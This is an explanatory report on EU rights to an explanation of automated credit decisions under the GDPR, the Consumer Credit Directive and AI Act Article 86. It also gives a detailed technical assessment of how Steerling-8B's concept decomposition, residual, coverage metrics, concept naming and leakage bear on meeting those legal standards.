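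A company might try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, so that a credit agency produces a score and a lender makes the decision. The Court of Justice addressed this in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. The law firm Arthur Cox's note *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the agency could deny making a decision, while the lender might not know how the agency had reached the score. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet likewise produced the score and the phone operator refused the contract.

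In the invented loan case, the GDPR right clearly applies if software turns the word "deny" into a refusal without human review. It is less clear whether the right applies if a loan officer reads the output first. SCHUFA concerned a score from an outside company, but its reasoning seems to extend to a lender's own model. An officer who almost always follows the model draws strongly on it, but one who treats it as a minor consideration probably doesn't.

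Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), it covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. For an ordinary consumer loan with a loan officer involved, Article 18(8) probably gives the applicant their strongest right to an explanation.

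The GDPR may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, criticised the proposal for weakening Article 22 but reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Until the two institutions agree on a text, Articles 15 and 22 remain as the Court interpreted them.

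### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person request an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing creditworthiness.

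The request goes to the "deployer", the organisation using the system. In the invented case that is the lender, even if another company built the model. The lender must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

The Act does not define "main elements", but the phrase refers to the lender's decision, which can involve more than the model's output. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application partly because the model's output was "deny" and partly because a payslip looks altered. The payslip is a main element of the decision, even though the model may never have processed it. To explain the system's role, the lender would have to say what the officer used the output for and how much it counted, which a concept decomposition does not show. But if the officer just followed the model, it would be hard to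 state the main elements without explaining why the output was "deny". A decomposition could help with that explanation.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European federation of consumer organisations (BEUC), argues for a broader explanation, covering the system's purpose, the specific personal data and other inputs, and how they led to the outcome. It should also let people recognise possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. BEUC relies heavily on the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, arguing that Article 86 uses the same wording. This slightly exaggerates the similarity, since Article 86 shares the word "meaningful" with the provision the Court interpreted, but not the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court's emphasis on being able to use one's rights could well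 apply to Article 86 too, but the words "main elements" are a weak basis for the full list that BEUC wants.

BEUC has asked for EU guidelines on these questions. Austria's social ministry has already published two documents about Article 86. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) covers the article's theoretical basis, and the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, 2025) covers how companies should respond to requests.

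Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A fully automated refusal therefore falls mainly under the GDPR. In consumer lending, the Consumer Credit Directive may also displace much of Article 86. It may not displace all of it, because an explanation of a creditworthiness assessment need not cover every main element of the decision to lend.

### When the AI Act applies

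The digital omnibus included a separate law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, found in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change or postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

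On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date, but it predates the amendments. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, says the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged, which supports this reading in general terms.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no Annex III system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list of uses in Annex III, which already exists.

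The rules for existing systems create a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply only if the design changes significantly from that date. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model if their design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these rules mean a private lender already using a model may owe no explanation under Article 86 now, and none after December 2027 unless the model's design changes significantly.

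| Rule | What it covers in lending | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Fully automated refusals, and scores that others draw strongly on | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments involving automated processing of personal data | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on output from a high-risk system | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading, with doubts about whether applicants can use it yet |
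| AI Act, Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 | Classification, design, documentation and use of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

An applicant refused a loan today should therefore rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

### What high-risk systems must document

The postponed rules include the AI Act's main documentation and transparency duties. A provider must prepare technical documentation for a high-risk system, including its design, data and testing, before selling it. The system must keep automatic logs. Under Article 13, it must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions. Lenders will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, and they will have to tell applicants that they are using it in decisions about them.

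A concept decomposition fits Article 13 better than it fits the GDPR, because an Article 13 explanation is for the lender's staff and can be more technical. But staff who rely on misleading concept names will misinterpret the output. A provider would therefore need to show that the names are accurate and explain what the residual and the unknown concepts mean for the user.

Under Article 77 of the Act, as amended, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can request this and other documentation created or maintained under the Act when they need it for their work. They go through the authority that supervises AI systems, which can get the documents from the provider or deployer. These bodies are a rough European counterpart to the examiner in the invented case, though they focus on discrimination, while the examiner is mostly concerned with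 how the bank manages its models.

The amendments also make it easier to test whether a lender's refusals vary with ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows lenders to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective. The test result would be much better evidence than a finding that a concept named "race" contributed nothing to "deny". The article doesn't require lenders to run such tests.

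### Whether technical explanations can comply

Several researchers doubt that technical explanations can do what European law requires, and SmarterArticles brings together three of their papers from 2026. In a systematic review, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber conclude that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Górski describes technical explanations as a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't, for mathematical reasons, show whether a decision was wrong.

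The review criticizes the research literature and doesn't on its own show that compliance is impossible. A method might satisfy the Court even if most papers about such methods misunderstand the law.

The claim about wrong decisions is stronger. A method that uses only the model and the application, such as a concept decomposition, describes how the model got from the application to a decision. It cannot show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, or whether the law allowed the lender to consider the applicant's address.

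The mathematical objection seems correct, but it doesn't settle the legal question. The Court requires only that people can contest a decision, and the applicant often has information that the model lacks. Suppose a breakdown shows that a concept called "bankruptcy" contributed heavily to "deny", and the applicant has never been bankrupt. If the concept's name is accurate, the breakdown and the applicant's knowledge together reveal a likely error that neither would reveal alone.

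Górski wants lenders to justify a refusal as a judge would. The Court's judgment doesn't require this, since a lender can explain its procedure and principles without defending them. Górski could fairly reply that a decision is hard to contest when the lender gives no argument for it. Still, a borrower who learns that age counted against them, as in his example, has a good starting point for a complaint about age discrimination.

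BEUC is more optimistic because it judges explanations by whether people can use them to complain. It proposes that consumers request an explanation under Article 86 and, if the answer suggests a breach, complain to the supervising authority. Companies would have to provide explanations without waiting for a request and promptly give reasons for any refusal. BEUC campaigned for Article 86, so its support is unsurprising, but it also warns that the right could become a formality without clear guidelines.

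The Court's reasoning is closer to BEUC's view than to Górski's, because the Court also judged explanations by what people can do with them. This is a reason to doubt SmarterArticles' claim that companies may produce explanations that are legally defensible yet almost useless to the people who get them. Under the GDPR, an explanation that doesn't help someone contest a decision should fail the Court's test. Companies may still send such explanations, and few people will go to court over a €10 phone contract.

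### Whether the explanation must identify a cause

The provisions on explanation require either meaningful information about the logic involved or the main elements of a decision, and none of them uses the word "cause". The Court of Justice connected the GDPR right to a person's ability to understand the decision and contest it. An explanation can support both without tracing everything that happened inside the model.

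The judgment requires a faithful explanation, since the words "actually applied" imply that it must match how the system computed the result. An explanation that merely sounds plausible is not enough, as Dun & Bradstreet's claim about equal weighting showed. The Court's example, that different data would have led to a different result, is a causal claim about the system, and a lender that makes such a claim needs evidence for it. The example is optional, so not every explanation must include a what-if statement.

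The law also requires less than a researcher might want from a causal account. The explanation can omit minor factors and intermediate steps, and it needn't show that the applicant's debts really make default more likely.

A concept decomposition meets part of this standard, because its arithmetic is faithful to the step that produced the logit. But an applicant would be told something like "your existing debt was the main reason", which is accurate only if the variable called "debt" held information about the applicant's debts. If it mostly held information about the neighbourhood, the lender would have repeated Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of giving a clear account of a procedure it had not applied.

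## How a concept-constrained model divides an output among concepts

Steerling-8B calculates its breakdown in a small module near the end of the model. A stack of 32 layers first turns the text of a loan application into hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The module splits each hidden state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, then adds the three together, and the model uses the total to score the tokens. Madsen and colleagues report that the module contains about 4% of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

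### From the hidden state to a table of contributions

The module contains two small networks. One gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1, and the other does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts. Each concept also has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learned in training. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results, separately for known and unknown concepts. The residual is whatever part of the hidden state these two sums fail to reproduce. In symbols,

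h = k + u + r

where k is the sum for known concepts, u the sum for unknown concepts and r the residual. The logit of a token y is h · W(y), so it splits in the same way:

ℓ(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + r · W(y)

Each known concept contributes its activation multiplied by the product of its direction and W(y). Training fixes both the direction and W(y), so only the activation differs between applicants. If the product is 1.5 for the concept "delinquency" and the token "deny", and an applicant with a record of late payments gets an activation of 0.8, the concept adds 1.2 to the logit of "deny". Activations can't be negative, so "delinquency" can never lower that logit.

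Here is an invented breakdown for the refused applicant.

| Part of the hidden state | Contribution to the logit of "deny" | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency (known) | 1.2 | 27% |
| Income (known) | 0.8 | 18% |
| Neighbourhood (known) | 0.3 | 7% |
| All unknown concepts | 1.5 | 34% |
| Residual | 0.6 | 14% |
| Total | 4.4 | 100% |

A real table would be longer, with at most 160 concept contributions per logit, because Guide Labs limited the module late in training to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token. The module selects these concepts before it scores any token, so it can't select them for their importance to "deny". It could leave out a concept with a low activation but a large effect on "deny", and that concept's contribution would end up in the residual.

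The row for unknown concepts can hide large individual contributions, because it is the sum of up to 128 of them, some negative. One unknown concept might add 2.0 while the others together subtract 0.5. The largest contribution to the refusal would then come from a concept without a name. People can sometimes name such concepts by looking at what activates them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. A lender would want to know if the concept for typing errors pushed its model towards "deny".

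For longer outputs, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over a chunk, a short passage of text. This method suits an essay better than a loan decision. If the model writes "deny" followed by a sentence of reasons, the chunk total includes contributions to every word of that sentence, and a concept could rank first because it influenced the wording. The lender should use the breakdown for the token "deny" alone. It can calculate this with a notebook in Guide Labs' public code repository, *Steerling*, which splits each token's logit into its known, unknown and residual parts.

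The lender also has to break down the hidden state from the right step of generation. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in, usually beginning with the token it is most confident about, so it can write the end of a sentence before the beginning. If it filled in "because of missed payments" before "deny", the hidden state that produced "deny" would already contain information about the stated reason. A breakdown of the finished text would use a different hidden state. To explain the procedure "actually applied", as the Court of Justice requires, the lender would need to record the hidden state at the step when the model filled in "deny".

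### What the training rewards

The formulas would work equally well if the concept named "delinquency" responded to text about recipes, so training has to connect the concepts to their names. It does this by penalising four kinds of error at once.

The language modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of tokens masked during training. It is the main objective for any model of this type, and it keeps the text fluent.

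The concept loss penalises differences between the known concepts' activations and the labels that an automated system attached to each chunk of training text. A label indicates that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, but not where. The software therefore calculates the probability that the concept is active for at least one of the blanked-out tokens in the chunk. If there are two such tokens and the activation is 0.5 for each, the probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

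This loss doesn't determine the activation at the particular token "deny", because a high activation at any one blanked-out token in the chunk is enough to satisfy it. The labels also describe the chunk that contains the token, so for a one-word answer they would describe the answer, perhaps as "loan refusal", and not the application several paragraphs earlier. The model may still learn to activate "delinquency" at "deny" because the application mentioned a missed payment, but the concept loss doesn't directly train it to do so. The invented table therefore probably makes the method look better than it is.

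The loss also trains an activation to show whether a topic is present, whereas Koh and colleagues' knee model predicted how bad a bone spur was. A concept called "income" in Steerling-8B should be active whenever the text is about income, whether the income is high or low, so the 0.8 in the table doesn't establish that the applicant's income was too low. Showing that would require a separate concept for low income, or an "income" activation that had come to depend on the amount.

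The reconstruction loss subtracts what the correctly labelled known concepts would contribute from the hidden state, then penalises the unknown concepts for any difference between their contribution and the remainder. If the known concepts matched their labels and the unknown concepts reproduced the remainder exactly, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss penalises correlation between the known sum and the unknown sum across many tokens, to discourage the unknown concepts from repeating what the known concepts already represent. Without it, the model could represent late payments partly under "delinquency" and partly under an unknown concept, and the table would understate their importance. The penalty reduces this duplication but doesn't rule it out, partly because it detects only linear relationships. Its measured value (lower is better) fell from 1.907 to 1.546 during mid-training,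 a shorter stage after the main training run, then rose to 2.863 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues aren't sure why it rose. A lender would most likely use the instruction-following version, and by this measure its known and unknown concepts overlap the most.

Guide Labs added two further safeguards. The language modelling loss rewards anything that helps predict text, so it can push extra information into a concept's activation, which is how leakage starts. To limit this, the training software at first replaced the model's own activations for known concepts with the correct labels. By the middle of the main run, it did so only half the time. Guide Labs phased the replacement out completely during mid-training because no labels are available when someone uses the model, so the last stage of training lacked this protection.

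The other safeguard is residual dropout, which randomly blanks out some of the residual during training so that the model can't depend on it. Guide Labs raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 for mid-training and kept it there.

### Why the parts always add up

The breakdown of a logit is exact, as Madsen and colleagues say, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the residual is defined as h − k − u. The three parts therefore add up to h whatever the concepts are.

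Suppose someone picks two directions at random, names them "astrology" and "fishing", gives them arbitrary activations and calls the remainder the residual. The breakdown of "deny" might then be astrology 2.0, fishing 1.5 and residual 0.9, which adds up to exactly 4.4 but is worthless as an explanation. The same can be done with any ordinary language model. Gao and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders, which find features in a finished model, for only approximately reproducing the hidden state. But listing the error as one more row would make a sparse autoencoder's total exact too.

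The breakdown is therefore exact by construction. This exactness lets an examiner see how much of the score lacks an explanation, but it is not evidence that the division into concepts is a good one. That evidence has to come from how much of the score the concepts account for and whether their names are accurate.

Since k + u + r equals h, the module passes on the same hidden state that it received. Removing the module from the finished model and scoring the tokens directly from h would give the same logits, apart from rounding. The concepts influenced the model during training, when dropout and the substituted labels usually made the total differ from h. In normal use, though, the residual exactly offsets any error in the concepts.

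*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design, in which the module had no residual and passed on only k + u. Anything the concepts did not reproduce could not affect the output, so each logit consisted entirely of concept contributions.

Madsen and colleagues kept a residual in the final model because a smaller model without one was clearly worse at predicting text. They had trained two smaller models with about 1.5 billion parameters each, one with a residual and one without. The model without a residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, compared with 36% for the other. They didn't know how this gap would change in a larger model and decided not to risk it.

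When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026, it reported a different experiment, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tasks. The two results are compatible, because a model may need the residual while it is learning and depend on it much less afterwards, especially if dropout has trained it to work without the residual.

The second experiment is better evidence for the concepts than the exact sum is. Without the residual, k + u has to produce the logits by itself, so the concepts must affect the output. However, k + u includes the unknown concepts, and removing the residual could change the answer in a borderline loan application even though its average effect on standard tasks is small. A cautious lender could run the model without the residual for every decision. The table would then add up to 3.8, all of it from concepts,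 though 39% would still come from unnamed ones.

### How much the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure what they call concept contribution. For each token, they take the absolute values of the known, unknown and residual parts of the logit, and divide the first two by the total of all three:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

They then average the result over many tokens of text that was not in the model's training data. The average was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after training on instructions.

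In the loan case, the known concepts contribute 2.3, the unknown concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.6. Concept contribution is therefore 3.8 / 4.4, or 86%, close to the published averages. But the known concepts alone contribute only 2.3 / 4.4, or 52%. A lender could correctly report the 86% figure even though nearly half of the score for "deny" came from the unknown concepts and the residual, which have no names.

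The published averages for Steerling-8B combine known and unknown concepts, so they don't show how much the known concepts contribute. Either group could account for nearly all of the 0.876. A regulator should ask for a separate figure for each group, measured on loan applications, since an average over general text may not hold for them. The public notebook makes this fairly easy to check.

The gap matters most for the factors the lender would like to call unimportant. "Neighbourhood" contributes 0.3, or 7% of the total, and another 2.1 comes from the unknown concepts and the residual. The applicant's neighbourhood accounts for 7% of the total if none of that 2.1 reflects it, and 55% (2.4 of the 4.4) if all of it does. The true share could be even higher if positive and negative contributions cancel within the 2.1, or if some information about the neighbourhood is stored under "delinquency".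 The table can't narrow this range. The independence loss gives some reason to expect the lower end, but hardly enough to support a claim that the lender did not discriminate.

Another problem is that the formula uses absolute values, so concept contribution can be high even when the concepts' effects cancel out. Suppose the known concepts add 5.0 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 5.0 and the residual adds 0.5. The logit is 0.5, the same as the residual alone would have produced, but concept contribution is 10 / 10.5, or 95%. All the parts in the invented table are positive, so the problem doesn't arise there, but a lender should report the signed amounts along with the percentage.

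Coverage also depends on ordinary engineering decisions. To save memory, Guide Labs compresses the directions of the unknown concepts to about one-fifteenth of their size. In a test on the smaller model, this reduced concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, because the compressed concepts left more to the residual, but it did not noticeably affect the model's abilities. A developer who had to satisfy a regulator might have decided not to compress them.

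Concepts may account for more of the output in larger models. Madsen and colleagues found that concept contribution, which includes more than the named concepts, rose as they trained models with more computing power. They used the smaller models to predict the result for Steerling-8B, which was 87.6%. A formula based on computing power alone predicted 91.5%, and one that treated model size and the amount of training text separately predicted 84.4%. Under the first formula, the share eventually approaches 100%, while under the second it levels off at about 86%, which Steerling-8B has already passed. The upward trend seems real, but it isn't a good basis for promising a regulator that the residual will disappear.

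### The cost in capability

After mid-training but before training on instructions, Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven standard tests. Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, averages 48.2, and the other models of similar size that Madsen and colleagues list range from 49.3 to 67.3. Madsen and colleagues estimate that these models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training as Steerling-8B. The instruction-following version compares less well, averaging 33.6 on six tests, while the three strongest models in that comparison score between 51.7 and 55.4.

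It is hard to tell from these scores how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because Steerling-8B also had less training. Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test on pairs of smaller models, trained with and without the concept module, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Training the largest of these models without concepts took about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and training Steerling-8B took roughly 760 times as many. The penalty could plausibly stay the same at Steerling-8B's size, but this is an extrapolation.

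For a lender, the more relevant comparison is with the model it would otherwise use. A poor decision can still be explained, but the applicant would presumably prefer a better decision.

### The five conditions for an inherently interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues define "inherently interpretable" by five conditions. The definition covers only particular kinds of explanation and intervention, so meeting it doesn't make the whole model transparent, as they acknowledge. The breakdown starts from the hidden state, and it is about as hard as in any other model to tell how 32 layers of arithmetic turned the application into that state.

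**Nativeness** means that the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. Steerling-8B's concepts meet this condition in that the module calculates them and adds them to the hidden state it passes on. They meet it less well if nativeness means that the output depends on them, because the residual makes up for any difference.

**Agreement** means that the explanation correctly predicts, within some tolerance, how an intervention will change the logit. Madsen and colleagues say that an additive design like theirs achieves this with a tolerance of zero. Suppose the examiner sets the activation of "delinquency" to zero. According to the table, the logit of "deny" should fall by 1.2, from 4.4 to 3.2. It will if the software keeps the residual at its old value. If the software instead recalculates the residual as h − k − u, the residual rises from 0.6 to 1.8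 and the logit stays at 4.4.

Even with the residual held fixed, the prediction is correct for the same reason that the sum is exact. Removing "astrology" from the random breakdown would reduce the logit by exactly 2.0, so perfect agreement on this kind of edit can't distinguish good concepts from arbitrary ones. Interventions earlier in the model, or in the application, are more informative because their effects are harder to predict.

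**Validity** means that the intervention puts the model in a situation its training prepared it for. A diffusion model like Steerling-8B has an advantage here because it saw blanked-out text throughout its training. To find out whether a missed payment mattered, the lender can blank out that line of the application and run the model again. An ordinary language model might behave strangely when part of its input is missing.

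However, Madsen and colleagues score parts of the input with integrated gradients. This method changes a token's internal representation from a blank to the real word in many small steps, and adds up how sensitive the logit is along the way. The model seems to have been trained only on the two ends of this path, not on the whole path as they describe, because a token in training is either blank or present. Blanking out the line and rerunning the model would fit their own condition better.

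Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to a concept's activation instead of a logit, to find which input words activated the concept. If the method works, it could link the concept "delinquency" to a particular missed payment, as a GDPR explanation would need to.

Guide Labs also offers to trace Steerling-8B's outputs to training data, but it claims much less for this method. The system averages the hidden states over a chunk of output and searches about 11 billion chunks of training text for the most similar ones. Madsen and colleagues say that this shows similarity, not influence. For the refused applicant, the search might return articles about mortgage defaults. That wouldn't show that the articles made the model more likely to output "deny", or that the model would have approved the loan if Guide Labs had left them out. Showing that would require estimating how the model would have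 behaved after different training, which Madsen and colleagues consider impractical at this scale.

**Coverage** means that the concepts account for at least a certain fraction of the prediction and that the explanation reports the residual. The definition doesn't fix the fraction, so a regulator could set its own. With a threshold of 80%, the invented refusal would pass only if unknown concepts count toward the fraction.

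Unknown concepts probably shouldn't count towards coverage, given the last condition. **Interpretation** means that each concept's description accurately reflects what its variable represents. An unknown concept can't meet this condition until someone writes a description for it. Counting it before then would credit the explanation with something nobody can yet understand.

The descriptions of known concepts can be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, and changing the variable would have exactly the predicted effect, but the name would be misleading. In the loan case, the table would still show 1.2 for "delinquency" even if that variable also contained information about the applicant's neighbourhood.

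## Whether a concept's name describes what the model stored there

In the invented breakdown, "delinquency" adds 1.2 to the logit of "deny". An examiner can use that figure only if the variable holds information about late payments, and the examiner can't tell this from the exact sum. Guide Labs used a labelling system called Atlas to choose the names of the known concepts before it trained Steerling-8B, then trained the model to match them. The names might therefore not fit the texts that Atlas attached them to, or the trained variables might hold something other than what the names describe. Guide Labs has tested the first possibility with volunteers or staff, but has much less evidence on the second.

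### How Atlas labels text

Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model called Mistral-Small then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, producing about 14 million different tags, many of them near-duplicates.

Software grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. One cluster might contain "late payment", "missed instalment" and "overdue loan". Mistral judged how well the tags in each cluster fit together, and Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 clusters whose tags fit poorly. Mistral then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. After merging near-duplicates, Guide Labs had about 33,600 names. It added fixed lists of about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 that it calls alignment-relevant,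 bringing the total to 33,732.

The training corpus contained about 11 billion chunks, so Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to label them, using about 2.3 million chunks that already had labels. The annotator's labels seem somewhat less accurate than the originals. When Mistral rated how well labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, the original labels averaged 3.50 and the annotator's averaged 2.94. A 3 means that the concept is moderately present, and a 2, which Madsen and colleagues counted as a success, means that the connection is weak or tangential.

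Mistral may score strictly, since people who rated small samples of the tags and original labels gave scores about 0.4 higher. But it also scored labels derived from its own tags and names, so a lender should want more human checks than these.

The names reflect the subjects of the documents, with science accounting for 38% and the social sciences for 15%. A lender would have to check whether the list distinguishes between things that matter in its business, such as a missed mortgage payment and a missed phone bill.

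### What a label leaves out

The labels don't mark where in a chunk a concept occurs, and a missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent. Ismail and colleagues treat unlabeled concepts as "unknown" rather than "negative", because nobody checked which concepts were absent. Guide Labs trained the annotator with a method designed for data labeled this way.

Steerling-8B's own concept loss doesn't seem to account for missing labels in the same way. As Madsen and colleagues write it, the loss penalises the model for activating a concept in any chunk that lacks the label, as if the concept were known to be absent. If the annotator overlooked a reference to an ethnic group, Steerling-8B would have learned to keep that concept's activation low for similar text.

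Guide Labs did use labels for individual tokens in four short phases of mid-training, on a dataset of about 400 million tokens. These phases were meant to make the model respond when a user deliberately strengthens a concept. The ordinary concept loss was off during them, so they do little to fix the problem.

### What the human study tested

A language model can write a convincing name for a group of texts that have nothing meaningful in common. Madsen and colleagues checked for this in two phases. They picked 100 concepts from across the library and, for each one, listed the words unusually common in chunks with that label. They scored each word by dividing its frequency in those chunks by its frequency in all chunks. If "overdue" made up 0.2% of the words in chunks labelled "delinquency" and 0.01% of words overall, it would score 20.

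In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these word lists. They wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. Annotators found a recognisable concept (a rating of 4 or 5) in 55% of the 303 responses, gave a borderline rating in 27%, and found the list incoherent or noisy in 17%.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

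| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject category | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did well, but Mistral saw a sample of each concept's tags, while the people had only the word list. The 2.72 is a little worrying for lending, where near-misses matter. "Late payment" and "default" would probably produce similar word lists, but they are very different reasons for refusing a loan.

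The bigger limitation is that the study didn't involve Steerling-8B. The word lists came from labelled text, so the results would have been the same if the model had never been trained. They support the claim that Atlas writes sensible names for groups of texts, but they don't show whether the variable called "delinquency" carries only information about delinquency. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the study validates the naming method and not every concept, and that some uses will need further audits. The second phase covered 0.1% of the library, so a lender would almost certainly have to run its own study of the concepts that appear in its refusals.

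### What the scores for the trained model show

Two of Guide Labs' measurements do concern the trained variables. In the first, known concept alignment, Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens whose logits the concept raises the most. The average rating after mid-training was 3.77, where a 4 means that most of the tokens fit the name and a 3 means that many are off-topic.

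The alignment score is decent evidence of how a concept affects the output. If "delinquency" raises the logits of "overdue" and "arrears", the name suits its effect. But the score doesn't measure what activates the concept, so it would be the same even if an applicant's postcode could activate "delinquency".

The second measurement, the concept loss, does compare activations with the annotator's labels on new text. Its value of 0.002 is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In Guide Labs' test of the annotator, each chunk received about eight labels. If that is typical, a model that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also score about 0.002. The loss did fall as Guide Labs trained larger models, so they were probably learning something from the labels. But the published figure is too coarse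 to show how well any particular activation matches its name. An error rate for a few dozen lending concepts would be far more useful.

### How extra information gets into a concept

Leakage can happen even when training doesn't reward it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and every 5, then trained a network to estimate the probability that each image was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network had to decide from those two numbers alone whether the digit was odd or even.

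The true answer to both questions was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first network's probabilities varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that variation. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so training on that task cannot explain the extra information in its answers.

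A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues created data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was yes if at least two were true. They gave a concept model variables for only two of the concepts. It scored an AUC of 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while a network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. The concept model had stored information about the third concept in the variables named after the other two, and each of those variables predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

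Mahinpei and colleagues tried to keep extra information out of the named variables by giving the model a spare variable for whatever the named concepts miss. The spare variable didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and the named variables still carried extra information. Steerling-8B's unknown concepts are the same remedy on a far larger scale. They may work better, but an examiner shouldn't assume so.

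In these experiments, leakage also made one concept look more important to the model's answer than it was in the rule that generated the data. A lender that ranks its reasons for refusing a loan by how much each concept contributed could overstate a reason in the same way.

Rounding each concept's value to yes or no removes much of the hidden information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on data where the concepts were useless by design. The models were still highly accurate with graded concept values, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded values, as expected when the concepts are useless. Steerling-8B uses graded activations, and even rounding them might not be enough. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about the input. Steerling-8B has tens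 of thousands of concepts, and which 32 it selects could also reveal information about the input.

### Measuring leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They score two kinds of leakage separately. Concepts-task leakage is how much more the trained variable reveals about the right answer than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage is how much more it reveals about the other concepts than the true concept does.

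In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may store clues about the spread under "tumour grade". A doctor who relies on that name and corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the spread too.

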